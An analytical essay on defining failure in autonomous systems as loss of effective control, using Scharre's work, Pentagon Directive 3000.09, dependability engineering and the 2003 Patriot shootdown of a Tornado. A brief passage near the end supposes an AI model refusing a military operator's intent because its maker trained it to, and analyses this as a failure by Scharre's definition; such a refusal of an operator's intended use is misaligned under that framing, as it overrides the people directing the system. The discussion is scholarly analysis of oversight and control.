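# Loss of effective control as the definition of failure in autonomous systems, and risk as probability and consequence

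## Autonomous systems, kinds of human control, and the vocabulary of risk

An autonomous system is a machine that performs a task on its own once someone activates it. The operator, the person who uses it, gives up some direct control in exchange for speed, endurance or free time. Before making that trade, the operator needs to know what could go wrong, how likely it is, and how bad it could get before someone steps in.

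In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, Paul Scharre (2016) defined the failure of an autonomous system as a loss of effective control, meaning that the system no longer behaves as its operator intends. He divided the risk into the probability of such a failure in a given environment and the damage the system could do there before the operator corrects it or it stops running. Both ideas apply beyond weapons, to a thermostat that lets a house freeze as well as to a missile that homes in on the wrong ship.

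If failure is defined as the loss of effective control, a machine can fail even when every part works. One of Scharre's examples is an alarm clock set to "p.m." instead of "a.m." The clock follows its setting, and the owner oversleeps. Scharre calls the underlying problem brittleness. A machine that follows its instructions exactly is reliable in the conditions its designers foresaw, but it has no common sense to fall back on in other conditions. Software bugs, worn parts, hacking and changes in the surroundings can all cause a loss of effective control.

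### Thermostats, cars and weapons

By this definition, toasters and thermostats are autonomous systems. A thermostat measures the temperature of a room and switches the heating on or off without its owner's attention. A self-driving car is also an autonomous system, though its task is far harder. Nobody can predict exactly when the car will have to brake or turn on a crowded street, so its passengers have to trust it to work that out during the trip. An autonomous weapon selects and engages targets. People set the criteria, such as a certain type of radar signal, but they do not choose the particular radar that the weapon attacks.

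In everyday speech, people tend to call a toaster or a landmine "automatic" and a programmable thermostat "automated", and some reserve "autonomous" for machines that learn. Scharre notes that the boundaries are vague and that people can disagree about what to call any given system. These words all describe how sophisticated a machine is, but whether anyone can stop it matters at least as much for judging risk.

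### Who can stop the machine

Scharre distinguishes three kinds of human control. In semi-autonomous operation, the machine performs a task, then stops and waits for a person's approval. This is usually called having a human "in the loop". In supervised autonomous operation, the machine carries on unless a person watching it steps in to halt it, and the human is "on the loop". In fully autonomous operation, nobody can observe the machine and intervene in time, and the human is "out of the loop". The operator will presumably find out what the machine did, but only afterwards.

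A thermostat can move from one kind of human control to another without being altered. It is supervised while its owner is at home and can feel the cold and turn the dial. When the owner leaves for the weekend, it becomes fully autonomous. If it has a web connection and the owner checks it by phone, it is supervised again, but only while the owner is looking and can change the setting remotely.

The kind of control therefore depends on the arrangement between person and machine, and a machine of any complexity can have any of the three kinds. A mechanical thermostat in an empty house is fully autonomous. An elaborate image-recognition program that picks out possible targets and then waits for an officer's decision is semi-autonomous. People who take "fully autonomous" to mean "very clever" are confusing the degree of human control with the complexity of the machine. *The Pentagon's Autonomous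 Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) argues that people still routinely confuse the terms for different kinds of autonomy.

Weapons that perform the same task can also be under different kinds of human control. Scharre compares two weapons that attack radars. Scharre classes the HARM, a missile that homes in on radar signals, as semi-autonomous because a person has chosen the target, and the Harpy, which loiters over a wide area and attacks radars it finds there, as fully autonomous. Two such weapons could differ in this way even if they carried the same sensor and targeting software.

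The US Department of Defense's policy *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) counts "fire and forget" homing missiles as semi-autonomous, even though nobody approves anything while they are in the air, because its test is whether an operator selected the target. Scharre's general scheme, with its pause for approval, fits this case only if one engagement counts as one task, so that the crew approves a shot, the missile carries it out, and the next shot needs a new approval. The label "semi-autonomous" therefore means little without a description of how much the machine does between approvals. A drone with permission to attack a whole list of targets does much more after one decision than a single missile does.

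### Hazard, harm, accident and risk

Suppose a family goes away for a week in January and relies on the thermostat to keep the house above freezing.

The hazard is the damage that could result if the thermostat performed its task incorrectly, such as burst pipes in an unheated house during a hard frost. Scharre calls this the inherent hazard and says it depends on the environment as well as the task, so the same thermostat presents hardly any in June. Harm is damage that actually happens to people or to things they value, such as a ruined ceiling. An accident is an unintended event that causes harm. If the heating cuts out during mild weather and the pipes survive, the thermostat has failed but there has been no accident.

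Probability is how likely the thermostat is to misbehave in the conditions where the family relies on it, say one winter week in a thousand. Consequence, in Scharre's usage, is how much damage it could do if it misbehaved, until someone corrects it or it stops running. If a neighbour looks in every evening, the probability stays the same but the consequence shrinks, because the house can go cold for only about a day instead of a week. Risk is probability and consequence considered together. One thermostat might often let the bedroom drop a few degrees, while another shuts the heating off altogether on rare occasions. To tell which was riskier, a householder would need to know both how often and how badly each one failed.

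Scharre ties a weapon's inherent hazard to its armament and the type of target. A system that drops 2,000-pound bombs is inherently more hazardous than one with a taser, and a weapon that targets people endangers civilians more than one that targets only tanks or radars.

A weapon can cause great harm while working perfectly, as when a bomb destroys the target its crew chose. Harm alone therefore cannot define failure for weapons. US policy uses the term "unintended engagement" for the outcome it seeks to avoid, meaning the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target. The term also includes collateral damage beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow.

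### Where the definition comes from

Scharre led the Defense Department working group that drafted Directive 3000.09, the policy on autonomy in weapons that Deputy Secretary of Defense Ashton Carter signed on 21 November 2012. One of the directive's two purposes is to minimise "the probability and consequences of failures" that could lead to unintended engagements, and Scharre's later account of risk uses the same two elements. The directive defines failure broadly, to include any inability of a system to perform as its makers intended or designed, and lists causes such as coding errors, jamming, decoys and unexpected situations on the battlefield.

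The main difference between the 2012 directive and Scharre's 2016 report is how they treat loss of control. The directive lists it, alongside unintended engagements, as one possible result of a failure, and its policy section specifies loss of control to unauthorised parties. A hacker seizing a drone would be an example. Scharre's report defines failure itself as loss of effective control, whether or not an intruder is involved.

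The Center for a New American Security, a think tank where Scharre was a senior fellow, published that report as part of its Ethical Autonomy Project, but the report deals only with safety, not ethics or law. Scharre asked what makes control effective, while other writers were debating what "meaningful human control" over weapons would require, which involves moral and legal responsibility.

Scharre also assumes that the weapon works properly under most conditions and that a military could use it lawfully in at least some isolated situations, such as undersea with no civilians present. He admits that this is contestable. The assumption lets him focus on how much extra risk a military takes on when it chooses an autonomous weapon over a semi-autonomous one that keeps a person in the loop. The report does not respond to those who doubt that autonomous weapons could ever be lawful. However,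 its definition of failure does not depend on the assumption, as the thermostat example shows.

### Directive 3000.09 since 2012

The Defense Department reissued the directive on 25 January 2023. Michael Horowitz, the official in charge of the policy and Scharre's co-author on earlier papers about autonomy, called the new version "not a major policy change" and stressed that it prohibits no particular weapon, Breaking Defense reported. As in 2012, the core requirement is that a weapon's design must let the people who command and operate it exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" about using force. The kind of human control partly determines how much review a weapon gets. Autonomous weapons outside a short list of exemptions need approval from senior officials twice, before formal development and again before fielding. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt, as are supervised weapons that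 defend bases, crewed craft or drones against incoming attack, provided they fire at objects and not at people.

Several smaller changes in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) bear on risk. Testing and training must now provide "sufficient confidence" that weapons function as anticipated, whereas the 2012 text required them to "ensure" it. The 2012 rules for senior review also called for designs that minimise the probability *or* consequences of failure, and the 2023 rules changed "or" to "and". Under a literal reading of the 2012 wording, a weapon that failed very rarely but catastrophically could have met the standard.

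A new passage defines minimising as reducing unintended engagements to acceptable levels while still meeting the mission's objectives, since a weapon that never fired would carry the lowest risk. The directive gives no figure for acceptable levels, but it makes the under secretary for research and engineering responsible for overseeing the choice of thresholds. The 2012 definition of an unintended engagement required damage, whereas a shot at the wrong target now seems to count even if it misses.

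One revision concerns changes in the kind of control during a mission. The 2012 text required that a semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned craft not begin choosing its own targets if it lost its communications link. The 2023 text drops that sentence and instead requires senior review of weapons that have both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes, unless an exemption applies.

On 5 June 2026, President Trump issued the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Secretary of War (the administration's title for the defense secretary) 90 days to update the directive and ordered a review of it every year. The memorandum defines "controllability" as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. This definition covers one half of effective control as Scharre describes it but omits the other, the operator's ability to predict what the system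 will do. The memorandum does separately call for reliable and robust systems. The 90 days ran out on 3 September. In late September the Pentagon had still not released the new directive, according to Washington Post reporting relayed in IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026). The 2023 version stays in force until a replacement takes effect.

NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes an April 2026 revision of US targeting doctrine that foresees a shift from systems in which a human initiates actions to systems in which AI initiates them and humans monitor. In Scharre's terms, this is a shift from semi-autonomous to supervised operation. A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. The two accounts could both be true, since the revision describes the future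 and the official was describing the present.

International rules are at an earlier stage. Governments have not agreed on a definition of a lethal autonomous weapon system, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. On 21 November 2026, members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms, agreed in Geneva to spend two years developing an instrument on such weapons. They chose the word "develop" after some delegations objected to "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. Around 100 countries wanted legally binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to a Reuters report in The News International, *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026). Because the convention works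 by consensus, the opponents could refuse to accept binding rules, and it is still undecided whether the eventual text will be legally binding.

An earlier draft framework required humans to review targets selected by AI, but the United States and Russia had already forced the removal of that requirement, IANS reported. The International Committee of the Red Cross wants a binding ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on those that target people directly, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). A ban on unpredictable weapons would legally require operators to be able to predict a weapon's behaviour.

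## Failure defined as loss of effective control

Scharre defines failure in an autonomous system as the loss of effective control, a situation in which the system "no longer is behaving in accordance with human operator intention". Operators have effective control when they can accurately predict how the system will behave in the environment where it is in use, including its limits and the conditions under which it will fail, and can take corrective action if it departs from what they intend. A ban on unpredictable weapons would secure only the first of these abilities.

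Prediction matters because many autonomous systems run with nobody watching. A family that sets its thermostat and leaves for a week exercises all its control before leaving, when it decides whether the thermostat is good enough for the house and the weather. If the family knows that the thermostat's batteries die in severe cold, it can change them, ask a neighbour to check the house, or stay home. A known weakness therefore need not reduce an operator's control, and Scharre considers the dangerous failures to be those nobody anticipated.

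### Each ability without the other

If a crew launches a Harpy over a stretch of sea where the only radars belong to enemy warships, they may know very well what it will attack, even though nobody can stop it after launch. Nathan Wood, of Hamburg University of Technology, defends this kind of control, arguing that people who fix the targeting parameters and other constraints before launch can keep both control and clear lines of responsibility, even if the weapon then selects and engages targets without human oversight. The argument depends on how well the crew knows that stretch of sea. If a neutral frigate with a similar radar sails in after the launch, the crew cannot stop the weapon, even if they learn that the frigate is there.

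Scharre thinks it is often a mistake to call complicated machines unpredictable, because their behaviour may be predictable and safe under most conditions. However, their operators cannot establish where those conditions end. When eight F-22 fighters first deployed to the Pacific, all their onboard computers shut down as they crossed the international dateline, and the Air Force nearly lost the aircraft. The testers knew about the dateline but had not found out what the software would do there.

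Neural networks, which learn from examples instead of following written rules, can be even harder to predict, because their mistakes may look nothing like a person's. In a 2015 experiment that Scharre describes, Anh Nguyen, Jason Yosinski and Jeff Clune found images that look like static or wavy lines to people, but that a network identified as animals and other objects with more than 99.6% confidence. The network was generally good at recognising objects, so an operator who had seen only its good results would have had no reason to expect these errors.

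A person can also correct a system without being able to predict its failures. Someone supervising a slow self-driving car may not know what will confuse it, but can still brake when it heads for a pedestrian. Scharre calls the human in this role a fail-safe, who may not prevent the failure but can limit the damage. At highway speed in dense traffic, the same brake and steering wheel offer only "the illusion of control", particularly to a driver who is not paying attention.

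Even an attentive person with full authority over a machine needs some understanding of it to control it. On 1 June 2009, ice disabled the airspeed indicators of Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic. The autopilot disengaged, leaving the pilots to fly the aircraft, and within eleven seconds they worked out that they had lost their airspeed readings. The plane was still flying normally. But the pilots kept misreading what it was doing, put it into a stall, and crashed, killing all 228 people on board. Scharre uses the crash to show how hard a complex aircraft can be for trained users to understand. It also shows that a person who steps in to correct a machine has to predict how it will respond.

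### An ability or an episode

Scharre's definition is ambiguous because effective control is an ability of the operator, whereas the failure he describes is an episode of machine behaviour. An operator can have this ability while the machine misbehaves, or lack it while the machine behaves perfectly. Scharre also describes the operator correcting the system after it has failed, which would be impossible if failure meant that the operator had lost the ability to correct it.

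Suppose an engineer is testing a self-driving car at walking pace on a closed track, with her foot over the brake. She knows from earlier runs that the car sometimes swerves at puddles. When it swerves at one, she stops it within a metre.

Under the behavioural reading of the definition, the car failed because the operator did not intend it to swerve, and most people would agree. Under the ability reading, nothing failed, because she saw the problem coming and dealt with it. The behavioural reading also fits the rest of Scharre's account. He treats the time between the start of a failure and the operator's correction as a key element of risk, which makes sense only if a system can be failing while someone can still correct it.

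The behavioural reading makes "loss of effective control" a misleading name. The engineer never lost control of the car in any ordinary sense. Similarly, if a semi-autonomous weapon proposed a friendly tank as a target and its officer refused, this would count as a "loss of effective control" even though the officer's control was working. Counting such events under that name would make the weapon sound much harder to control than it was.

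A system can behave well by luck. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) discusses an image classifier that learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies. It gave good results by detecting snow, which appeared behind most of the wolves and none of the huskies. Suppose rangers put this classifier in a drone that fires tranquilliser darts at wolves, and sent it beyond radio range into a snowy valley that happened to contain no dogs. The drone would dart only wolves, but the rangers would not know what rule it was following and could not have stopped it if a husky had wandered in.

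The drone did not fail on the behavioural reading, but on the ability reading the rangers never had effective control over it. This case favours the ability reading, because something was clearly wrong with the rangers' position even though every dart hit a wolf. Such luck also occurs in real life. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, describes a ferry that sailed from Dover to Zeebrugge with its bow doors open and arrived without incident. A few years later its sister ship, the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, left Zeebrugge with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. As Leveson recounts in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), the *Herald*'s captain could not see the doors from the wheelhouse and had no indicator light to show whether they were closed. He was in much the same position as the rangers, although a ferry is not an autonomous system.

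The ability reading has a more serious problem, though, because by definition nobody can correct a fully autonomous system in time. If lacking that ability counted as failure, a Harpy that destroyed exactly the radar its crew intended would have been failing since launch, and so would every thermostat in an empty house.

The ability reading is still wrong if it says that a system fails only when its operator can neither predict nor correct it, because operators can predict some failures. For example, a homeowner might know that the heating will cut out in a hard frost, go away anyway, and come back to burst pipes. The heating failed, but this version implies that it didn't, because the homeowner predicted the breakdown. The ability reading is also useless for estimating risk, because no version of it gives a failure a clear beginning or an amount of damage. It is better suited to describing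 a lasting condition, which is what people often mean by "loss of control" when they discuss general-purpose AI.

Scharre defines probability as the likelihood that the system will *behave* in a manner inconsistent with the operator's intentions, so "failure" is best kept for an episode of such behaviour and "effective control" for the operator's standing ability. That ability helps to explain the risk. An operator who can predict a system will keep it out of situations where it would misbehave, which lowers the probability of failure, and one who can correct it quickly reduces the damage. On this definition, the wolf drone has not failed yet, but the rangers are running a large risk without knowing it.

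### The Pentagon's wider definition

The Department of Defense's 2023 directive defines failure more broadly, to include any "actual or perceived degradation or loss of intended functionality" as well as an inability "to perform as intended or designed".

Under the directive's definition, a missile in a depot with a dead battery has already failed because it cannot perform. Under Scharre's, it has not yet failed. Both definitions mix abilities with events, but the directive's concerns the weapon's ability to perform, while Scharre's concerns the operator's ability to control it.

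Taken literally, the word "perceived" means that a crew's mistaken belief that a working air-defence gun has malfunctioned also counts as a failure. The directive does not explain why it includes mistaken beliefs. One plausible reason is that a crew that distrusts its gun may switch it off during an attack, with much the same result as a breakdown. But a count of failures on this basis would mix broken guns with crews' mistaken beliefs, which need different remedies.

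"As intended or designed" is also ambiguous. It could mean that a weapon fails only if it departs from both its design and its commander's intent, or that departing from either is enough. A weapon that follows its design but attacks something its commander never meant it to attack has failed only on the second, broader reading. The directive's list of causes favours that reading, since it includes "unanticipated situations on the battlefield", where a weapon might follow its design exactly and still do the wrong thing.

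The directive's description of operator-supervised weapons can account for the engineer and her swerving car. It says that operators of these weapons can step in and end an engagement, "including in the event of a weapon system failure", before the damage becomes unacceptable. Failure is therefore separate from loss of control, because the operators can still use their control after the weapon fails.

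Both halves of effective control appear elsewhere in the directive, as requirements on training and design. Operators must understand a weapon's capabilities and limitations under realistic conditions, and must have clear procedures for switching its functions on and off. Before a weapon enters service, senior reviewers must also verify that tests have shown programmers can change it fast enough to correct unintended behaviour discovered later. Such changes may prevent a failure on the next mission, but they are too slow to help one already under way.

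If a weapon cannot complete an engagement within the time and area its commander intended, the directive also requires it to break off or ask the operator for further input. A loitering weapon that runs out of time and breaks off has arguably failed under the directive, because it was unable to do its main job. It has not failed under Scharre's definition, because it did exactly what its commander wanted in that situation.

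### Failure as a departure from correct service

Engineers who build dependable computers had separate words for the ability and the episode more than a decade before Scharre's report. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines a failure as the event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. The period of incorrect service that follows is an outage, which ends when the system returns to correct service. Dependability is the ability to deliver service that people can justifiably trust.

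The word "justifiably" excludes the wolf drone, which delivered correct service that nobody had good grounds to trust. Avižienis and colleagues call the cause of a failure a fault, and a fault can lie dormant until the right conditions activate it. The fault in the F-22s was dormant until they crossed the dateline. The drone's fault was its classifier's reliance on snow, which would stay dormant until a dog walked through a snowdrift.

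Service is correct when it carries out the system's function, which is what people intend the system to do. Engineers describe the function in a specification, but they may leave something out, misinterpret a request, make an unwarranted assumption or mistype a number. A system can therefore comply fully with its specification and still fail, and people may recognise the failure only afterwards, from its consequences. Avižienis and colleagues accept that this can make failures "subjective and disputable".

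This is close to Scharre's view, since in both the final standard is what somebody wanted, not what the document says. For Scharre that person is the operator, which raises its own difficulties. Avižienis and colleagues refer to the system's function and its users, which leaves more room for argument about whose wishes count.

Another difference is that a dependability engineer has to say where the system ends. If the system is only the alarm clock set to "p.m.", it delivered correct service, because it rang at the time on its dial. If the system includes the person who set the clock, the wrong setting, which Avižienis and colleagues would call a configuration fault, led to a failure.

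Where to draw the boundary of a weapon system is still in dispute. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the Pentagon should treat the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike as a weapon system in its own right. If that software mistakes a bus for a rocket launcher and a missile flies precisely to the coordinates it receives, the larger system has failed even though the missile worked. Under Scharre's definition, the strike is a failure because no commander intended to hit a bus. That test is quicker to apply, but it doesn't identify which machine needs fixing.

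Dependability engineers also tolerate some failures. They say a system has suffered a "dependability failure" only when its failures are more frequent or more severe than its users have agreed to accept, much as the directive seeks to keep unintended engagements at acceptable levels. The agreed limit can change greatly. An early contract for a new American air traffic control system allowed three seconds of complete outage a year, and in 1994 a new contract raised the limit to five minutes. A single one-minute outage in a year would have exceeded the old limit but not the new one. Scharre's definition has no such threshold. Any departure from the operator's intention is a failure, and the assessment of risk separates trivial failures from terrible ones.

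### Accidents in which nothing breaks

Leveson argues that a system can be reliable without being safe, or the reverse. Reliability, in engineering, is the probability that something will meet its specified requirements over a given time and under given conditions. Safety is the absence of accidents, meaning unplanned and unacceptable losses. Leveson therefore rejects the popular assumption that a system will be safe if none of its parts fail.

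Leveson's leading example is NASA's Mars Polar Lander. When the spacecraft unfolded its landing legs during descent, the movement produced spurious signals. Engineers expected this noise, which did not indicate a fault in the legs. But the programmers had been told that such a signal meant the craft had touched down, so the software shut off the descent engines while the lander was still in the air, and it crashed. The legs and the software both met their requirements, but the designers had not considered how the two would interact. Leveson calls this a component interaction accident, to distinguish it from an accident in which a part breaks.

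If failure means that a part did not meet its requirements, an investigator who found nothing broken in the lander could conclude that it had not failed. Under Scharre's definition it did fail, because nobody at NASA intended the engines to stop in mid-air. This is a considerable advantage of defining failure by intention, especially for software, which does not wear out and often does exactly what its programmers wrote.

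The definition of failure also affects how people try to prevent accidents. If failure means broken parts, a natural remedy is to install spares. But a spare copy of the lander's software would have read the same signals and also shut off the engines. Extra safety equipment can even cause accidents. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, cite the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan, where in 1966 a piece of zirconium installed as an additional safety feature broke off and blocked the flow of coolant, melting part of the core. They prefer to remove hazards through design, for instance by simplifying a system or separating parts that could interfere with each other.

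Leveson's idea of safety also differs from effective control, because a machine can be fully under control and still be dangerous. She describes a chemical plant that reliably makes its product while releasing toxic material into the surroundings. If the managers know about the releases and tolerate them, the plant is behaving as its operators intend. It has not failed in Scharre's sense, but it still endangers people nearby.

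### Specification and intent

These definitions differ mainly over whether to judge a system against its specification or against somebody's intention. The table shows the four possible combinations.

| | Behaves as the operator intends | Does not behave as the operator intends |
|---|---|---|
| **Meets its specification** | A thermostat keeps an empty house at the temperature its owner chose. | The Mars Polar Lander's software shuts off the engines on a signal that, according to its requirements, means touchdown. |
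| **Breaches its specification** | Train doors that should open only at platforms have a faulty lock, and they open in a tunnel during a fire. | The computers on eight F-22s shut down as the jets cross the dateline. |

Scharre counts both cases in the right-hand column as failures and neither case in the left. An engineer concerned only with reliability would count the cases in the bottom row as failures. Under the broad reading of the Pentagon's directive, every case except the thermostat is a failure, and the thermostat would be one too if its owner wrongly thought it had stopped working.

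The train doors are a difficult case for Avižienis and colleagues, who count a breach of the functional specification as a failure but say that the real test is the function it describes. If the doors' function includes letting people escape from a fire, the specification was incomplete and the faulty lock happened to make up for the omission. Leveson uses train doors to show how safety requirements can conflict, since the doors must stay closed when the train is away from a platform but must open anywhere in an emergency.

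Leveson notes that human operators have often prevented accidents by ignoring the prescribed procedure, and that following the instructions helped to cause the serious 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Operators who depart from procedure tend to be praised if things turn out well and punished if they do not.

The train door example also shows why operators still need specifications. The passengers are glad that the lock was faulty, but the same fault might open the doors at full speed next week. An engineer can check the lock against its specification in the workshop, before anyone gets hurt. Intentions are harder to test against because they are often unstated, and people discover some of them only when a machine violates them.

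A case's place in the table can depend on the level at which the system is described. The lander's software met its specification, but the whole spacecraft was supposed to land on Mars intact, and judged against that requirement, the lander should be grouped with the F-22s. The table also doesn't account for luck, because it sorts systems by what they did. The wolf drone is therefore grouped with the thermostat that worked properly.

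### Effective control and meaningful control

"Meaningful human control" over a weapon requires both effective control and somebody who remains answerable for what the weapon does. The phrase became popular before anyone had worked out its requirements in detail. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven tried to develop a theory of it, starting from the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's account of when people are responsible for their own actions. They concluded that a system must satisfy two conditions.

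Under the *tracking* condition, the system must respond to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances, and to the facts that bear on them. The idea comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, and it concerns how the system would behave if circumstances were different. If children were present at a target, the system would have to register them, and if they were not, it would have to register their absence. If the commander's reasons for attacking changed as a result, the system's behaviour would have to change too. A system that avoids harming children only because none happened to be there does not meet the condition. The wolf drone also fails to meet it, because it would have darted a husky in the snow.

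The *tracing* condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to be in a position to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. That same person must also be able to understand that others may legitimately hold them responsible for those effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven compare this with a drunk driver, who may be incapable of driving properly at the moment of the crash but is responsible because of the earlier decision to drink. Control can therefore lie in decisions people made long before a weapon fires, which is close to Wood's position. It can also be absent when a person is in the loop, if that person only presses a button whenever a light comes on.

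Meaningful control largely overlaps with effective control. Someone who understands a system's abilities and effects can usually predict its behaviour, and a system that tracks the right facts will often do what its operator wants. But control can be effective without being meaningful. Suppose a drone operator knows exactly what the drone will do and can stop it at any moment, but believes that only the manufacturer has to answer for its strikes, while the manufacturer believes that only the operator does. The operator has fully effective control, but it is not meaningful because nobody both understands the drone and accepts responsibility for it.

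According to Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, a system can be under meaningful human control when it responds to the reasons of designers or lawmakers rather than the wishes of its user. They expect a self-driving car to follow the rules of the road whatever its driver thinks of them, so a car that refuses to speed when its driver wants to can still be under meaningful human control. Scharre would have to call that refusal a failure if the driver counts as the operator.

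Neither kind of control guarantees good behaviour. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine a commander who knows that a weapon cannot comply with the laws of war and uses it anyway in a deliberate unlawful attack. The weapon serves the commander's reasons, though they are bad, and the commander is culpable, so both conditions for meaningful human control hold. The commander also has effective control, because the weapon does what the commander intends, so the attack is a crime but not a failure under this definition.

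They worry more about a subtler case, in which the programmers of a weapon know its limits but assume that commanders are responsible for how they use it. The commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate what the weapon can do because they lack training. Nobody means any harm, and the programmers and commanders together have the knowledge and sense of duty that the tracing condition demands, but no single person has both. The commanders also lack effective control, since they cannot predict where the weapon will fail. Better training for them would help with both problems.

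Better records would help much less. *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026), from DKI APCSS, a US defence institute in Hawaii, distinguishes traceability from accountability. Traceability is the technical ability to reconstruct how a system reached its output from logs and data, while accountability requires a person to answer for the consequences. The paper also argues that fears about opaque algorithms overlook how opaque human decisions in combat have always been. That is a fair reply to anyone who thinks unexplained decisions are new in war, but it does not settle who, if anyone, among the programmers and commanders is accountable, since their weapon might keep flawless logs of every target it chose.

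## Operator intent as the standard of correct behaviour

Like the Mars Polar Lander's software, a weapon can do harm while working exactly as its makers specified. In March 2003 an American Patriot air and missile defence battery shot down a British Tornado jet over Kuwait. The Patriot's computer had applied its programmed criteria correctly.

### The Tornado

Tornado ZG710 was returning to Ali Al Salem air base after a mission over Iraq and had just begun to descend. A Patriot crew on the ground was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when its radar display showed a symbol for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar signals, coming straight at them. The battery sent out an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal, which friendly aircraft answer automatically, and got no reply. The crew had about a minute to decide. They fired, and their missile killed both men in the aircraft,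 Kevin Main and David Williams, according to MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005).

The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of an RAF board of inquiry. The Patriot's computer identified hostile missiles by their flight profile and other features, including the lack of an IFF response. Its criteria for anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they were based on the many models available worldwide, and the Tornado's descent met them. The board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq.

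Several other things had gone wrong. The Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a loss of power that the cockpit did not display. The battery had no codes loaded for the simpler, unencrypted form of IFF that all coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew relied on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and had a poor picture of the airspace. The board called the battery's operation "autonomous" because of this isolation. The weapon itself was semi-autonomous, since the crew had to approve each engagement, as Scharre notes. (Scharre dates the shootdown to 24 March, but the inquiry puts it at 2.48 a.m. local time on 23 March.)

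A search for broken parts would have found the IFF fault in the aircraft, but the Patriot had followed its criteria and its crew had followed the rules of engagement. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command, which ran the American investigation, blamed the Tornado's IFF for the misidentification and concluded that the Patriot crew had fired in "perceived self-defense".

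The Patriot's computer met its specification but failed by the standard of operator intent, because nobody in the coalition wanted to shoot down a Tornado. Judging by intent is more useful to an army because it gives people a reason to fix the criteria in the specification.

Operator intent is also a better standard when someone hijacks a machine. If an intruder uses a stolen password to take over a drone, the drone's software may be handling a valid command as designed. The fault shows up only when someone compares the drone's behaviour with what its real operator wants.

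### Commanders, operators and designers

Everyone on the coalition side would have agreed that the Tornado should not have been shot down. In other cases the people involved want different things, and someone has to decide whose intention counts.

In 2012 the Department of Defense defined an unintended engagement by what "human operators" did not intend to target. That definition mentioned the commander's intent only as one of the limits on collateral damage. The department's 2023 definition refers to what "commanders or operators" did not intend.

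Suppose a commander tells a gun crew to defend a bridge and leave passing boats alone. The operator thinks one boat looks suspicious and sets the gun to fire on it. Under the main clause of the 2012 definition, this is not an unintended engagement, because the operator intended it. Under the 2023 definition, the answer depends on how "or" is read. If an engagement is unintended whenever either person did not intend the target, shooting at the boat now counts. If it is unintended only when neither of them did, shooting at the boat still doesn't count, and the new definition is narrower than the old one in one respect, because it excludes a strike that the commander intended but the operator did not.

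The "either" reading makes more sense for a safety policy. It also fits the directive's separate requirement that engagements be consistent with "commander and operator intentions". Under this reading, each target in effect needs the agreement of two people. If the operator sees a school bus and calls off an attack that the commander ordered, a weapon that attacks anyway has failed, even though it is following the commander's order.

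Designers' intentions would be a worse standard than operators' intentions. A specification is largely a record of what designers wanted, so their intentions would have most of the same problems as a standard. Whoever set the Patriot's criteria presumably wanted it to recognise any anti-radiation missile it might meet, but the crew in Kuwait needed it to recognise Iraqi ones.

The makers of general-purpose AI may also have firm views about how their customers use it. Bloomberg News reported that Anthropic, whose AI the Pentagon uses on classified networks, fell out with the department after insisting that humans should make the final decision to use force. If a model refused to run a weapon unsupervised because its maker had trained it to refuse, it would be acting as its maker intended but against the intent of the military operator, which would be a failure by Scharre's definition.

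The White House's June 2026 memorandum favours the government in such disputes. It requires agencies to ensure that no "commercial entity or adversary" can block the use of an AI system that the armed forces depend on, or materially modify it without government approval. The same rule therefore covers a supplier's restrictions and an enemy's sabotage. The memorandum also calls for "steerability", which it defines as the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour towards a given set of objectives, but it does not specify whose objectives.

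The law differs from the intent of both commanders and operators because it limits what they may do regardless of what they want. The Patriot crew complied with their rules of engagement and still killed two allies. The RAF board concluded that those rules were not robust enough to protect a friendly aircraft that the Patriot system had misclassified as a missile.

### One act under two descriptions

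In one sense, the Patriot crew hit their intended target, because they meant to destroy the object on their screen and that object was the Tornado.

The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe analysed this kind of case in *Intention* (1957). A man may know that he is sawing a plank without knowing that it is Smith's plank. His single act is intentional under the description "sawing a plank" but not under "sawing Smith's plank". Likewise, the crew intentionally fired at what they took to be an incoming missile, but they did not intentionally destroy a British aircraft.

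The Pentagon's definition concerns "persons or objects" that people did not intend to target, but it doesn't specify the description under which a target must be intended. If picking out a symbol on a screen is enough, the Tornado was an intended target, and the definition excludes exactly the kind of accident it ought to cover. Anscombe's book suggests a way to choose the description. On her account, an action is intentional when the question "Why?" applies to it in the sense in which the answer gives the person's reason for acting. If asked why they fired, the crew would have answered that a missile was about to hit them. The test should use the description that gave them their reason, and the Tornado didn't fit it.

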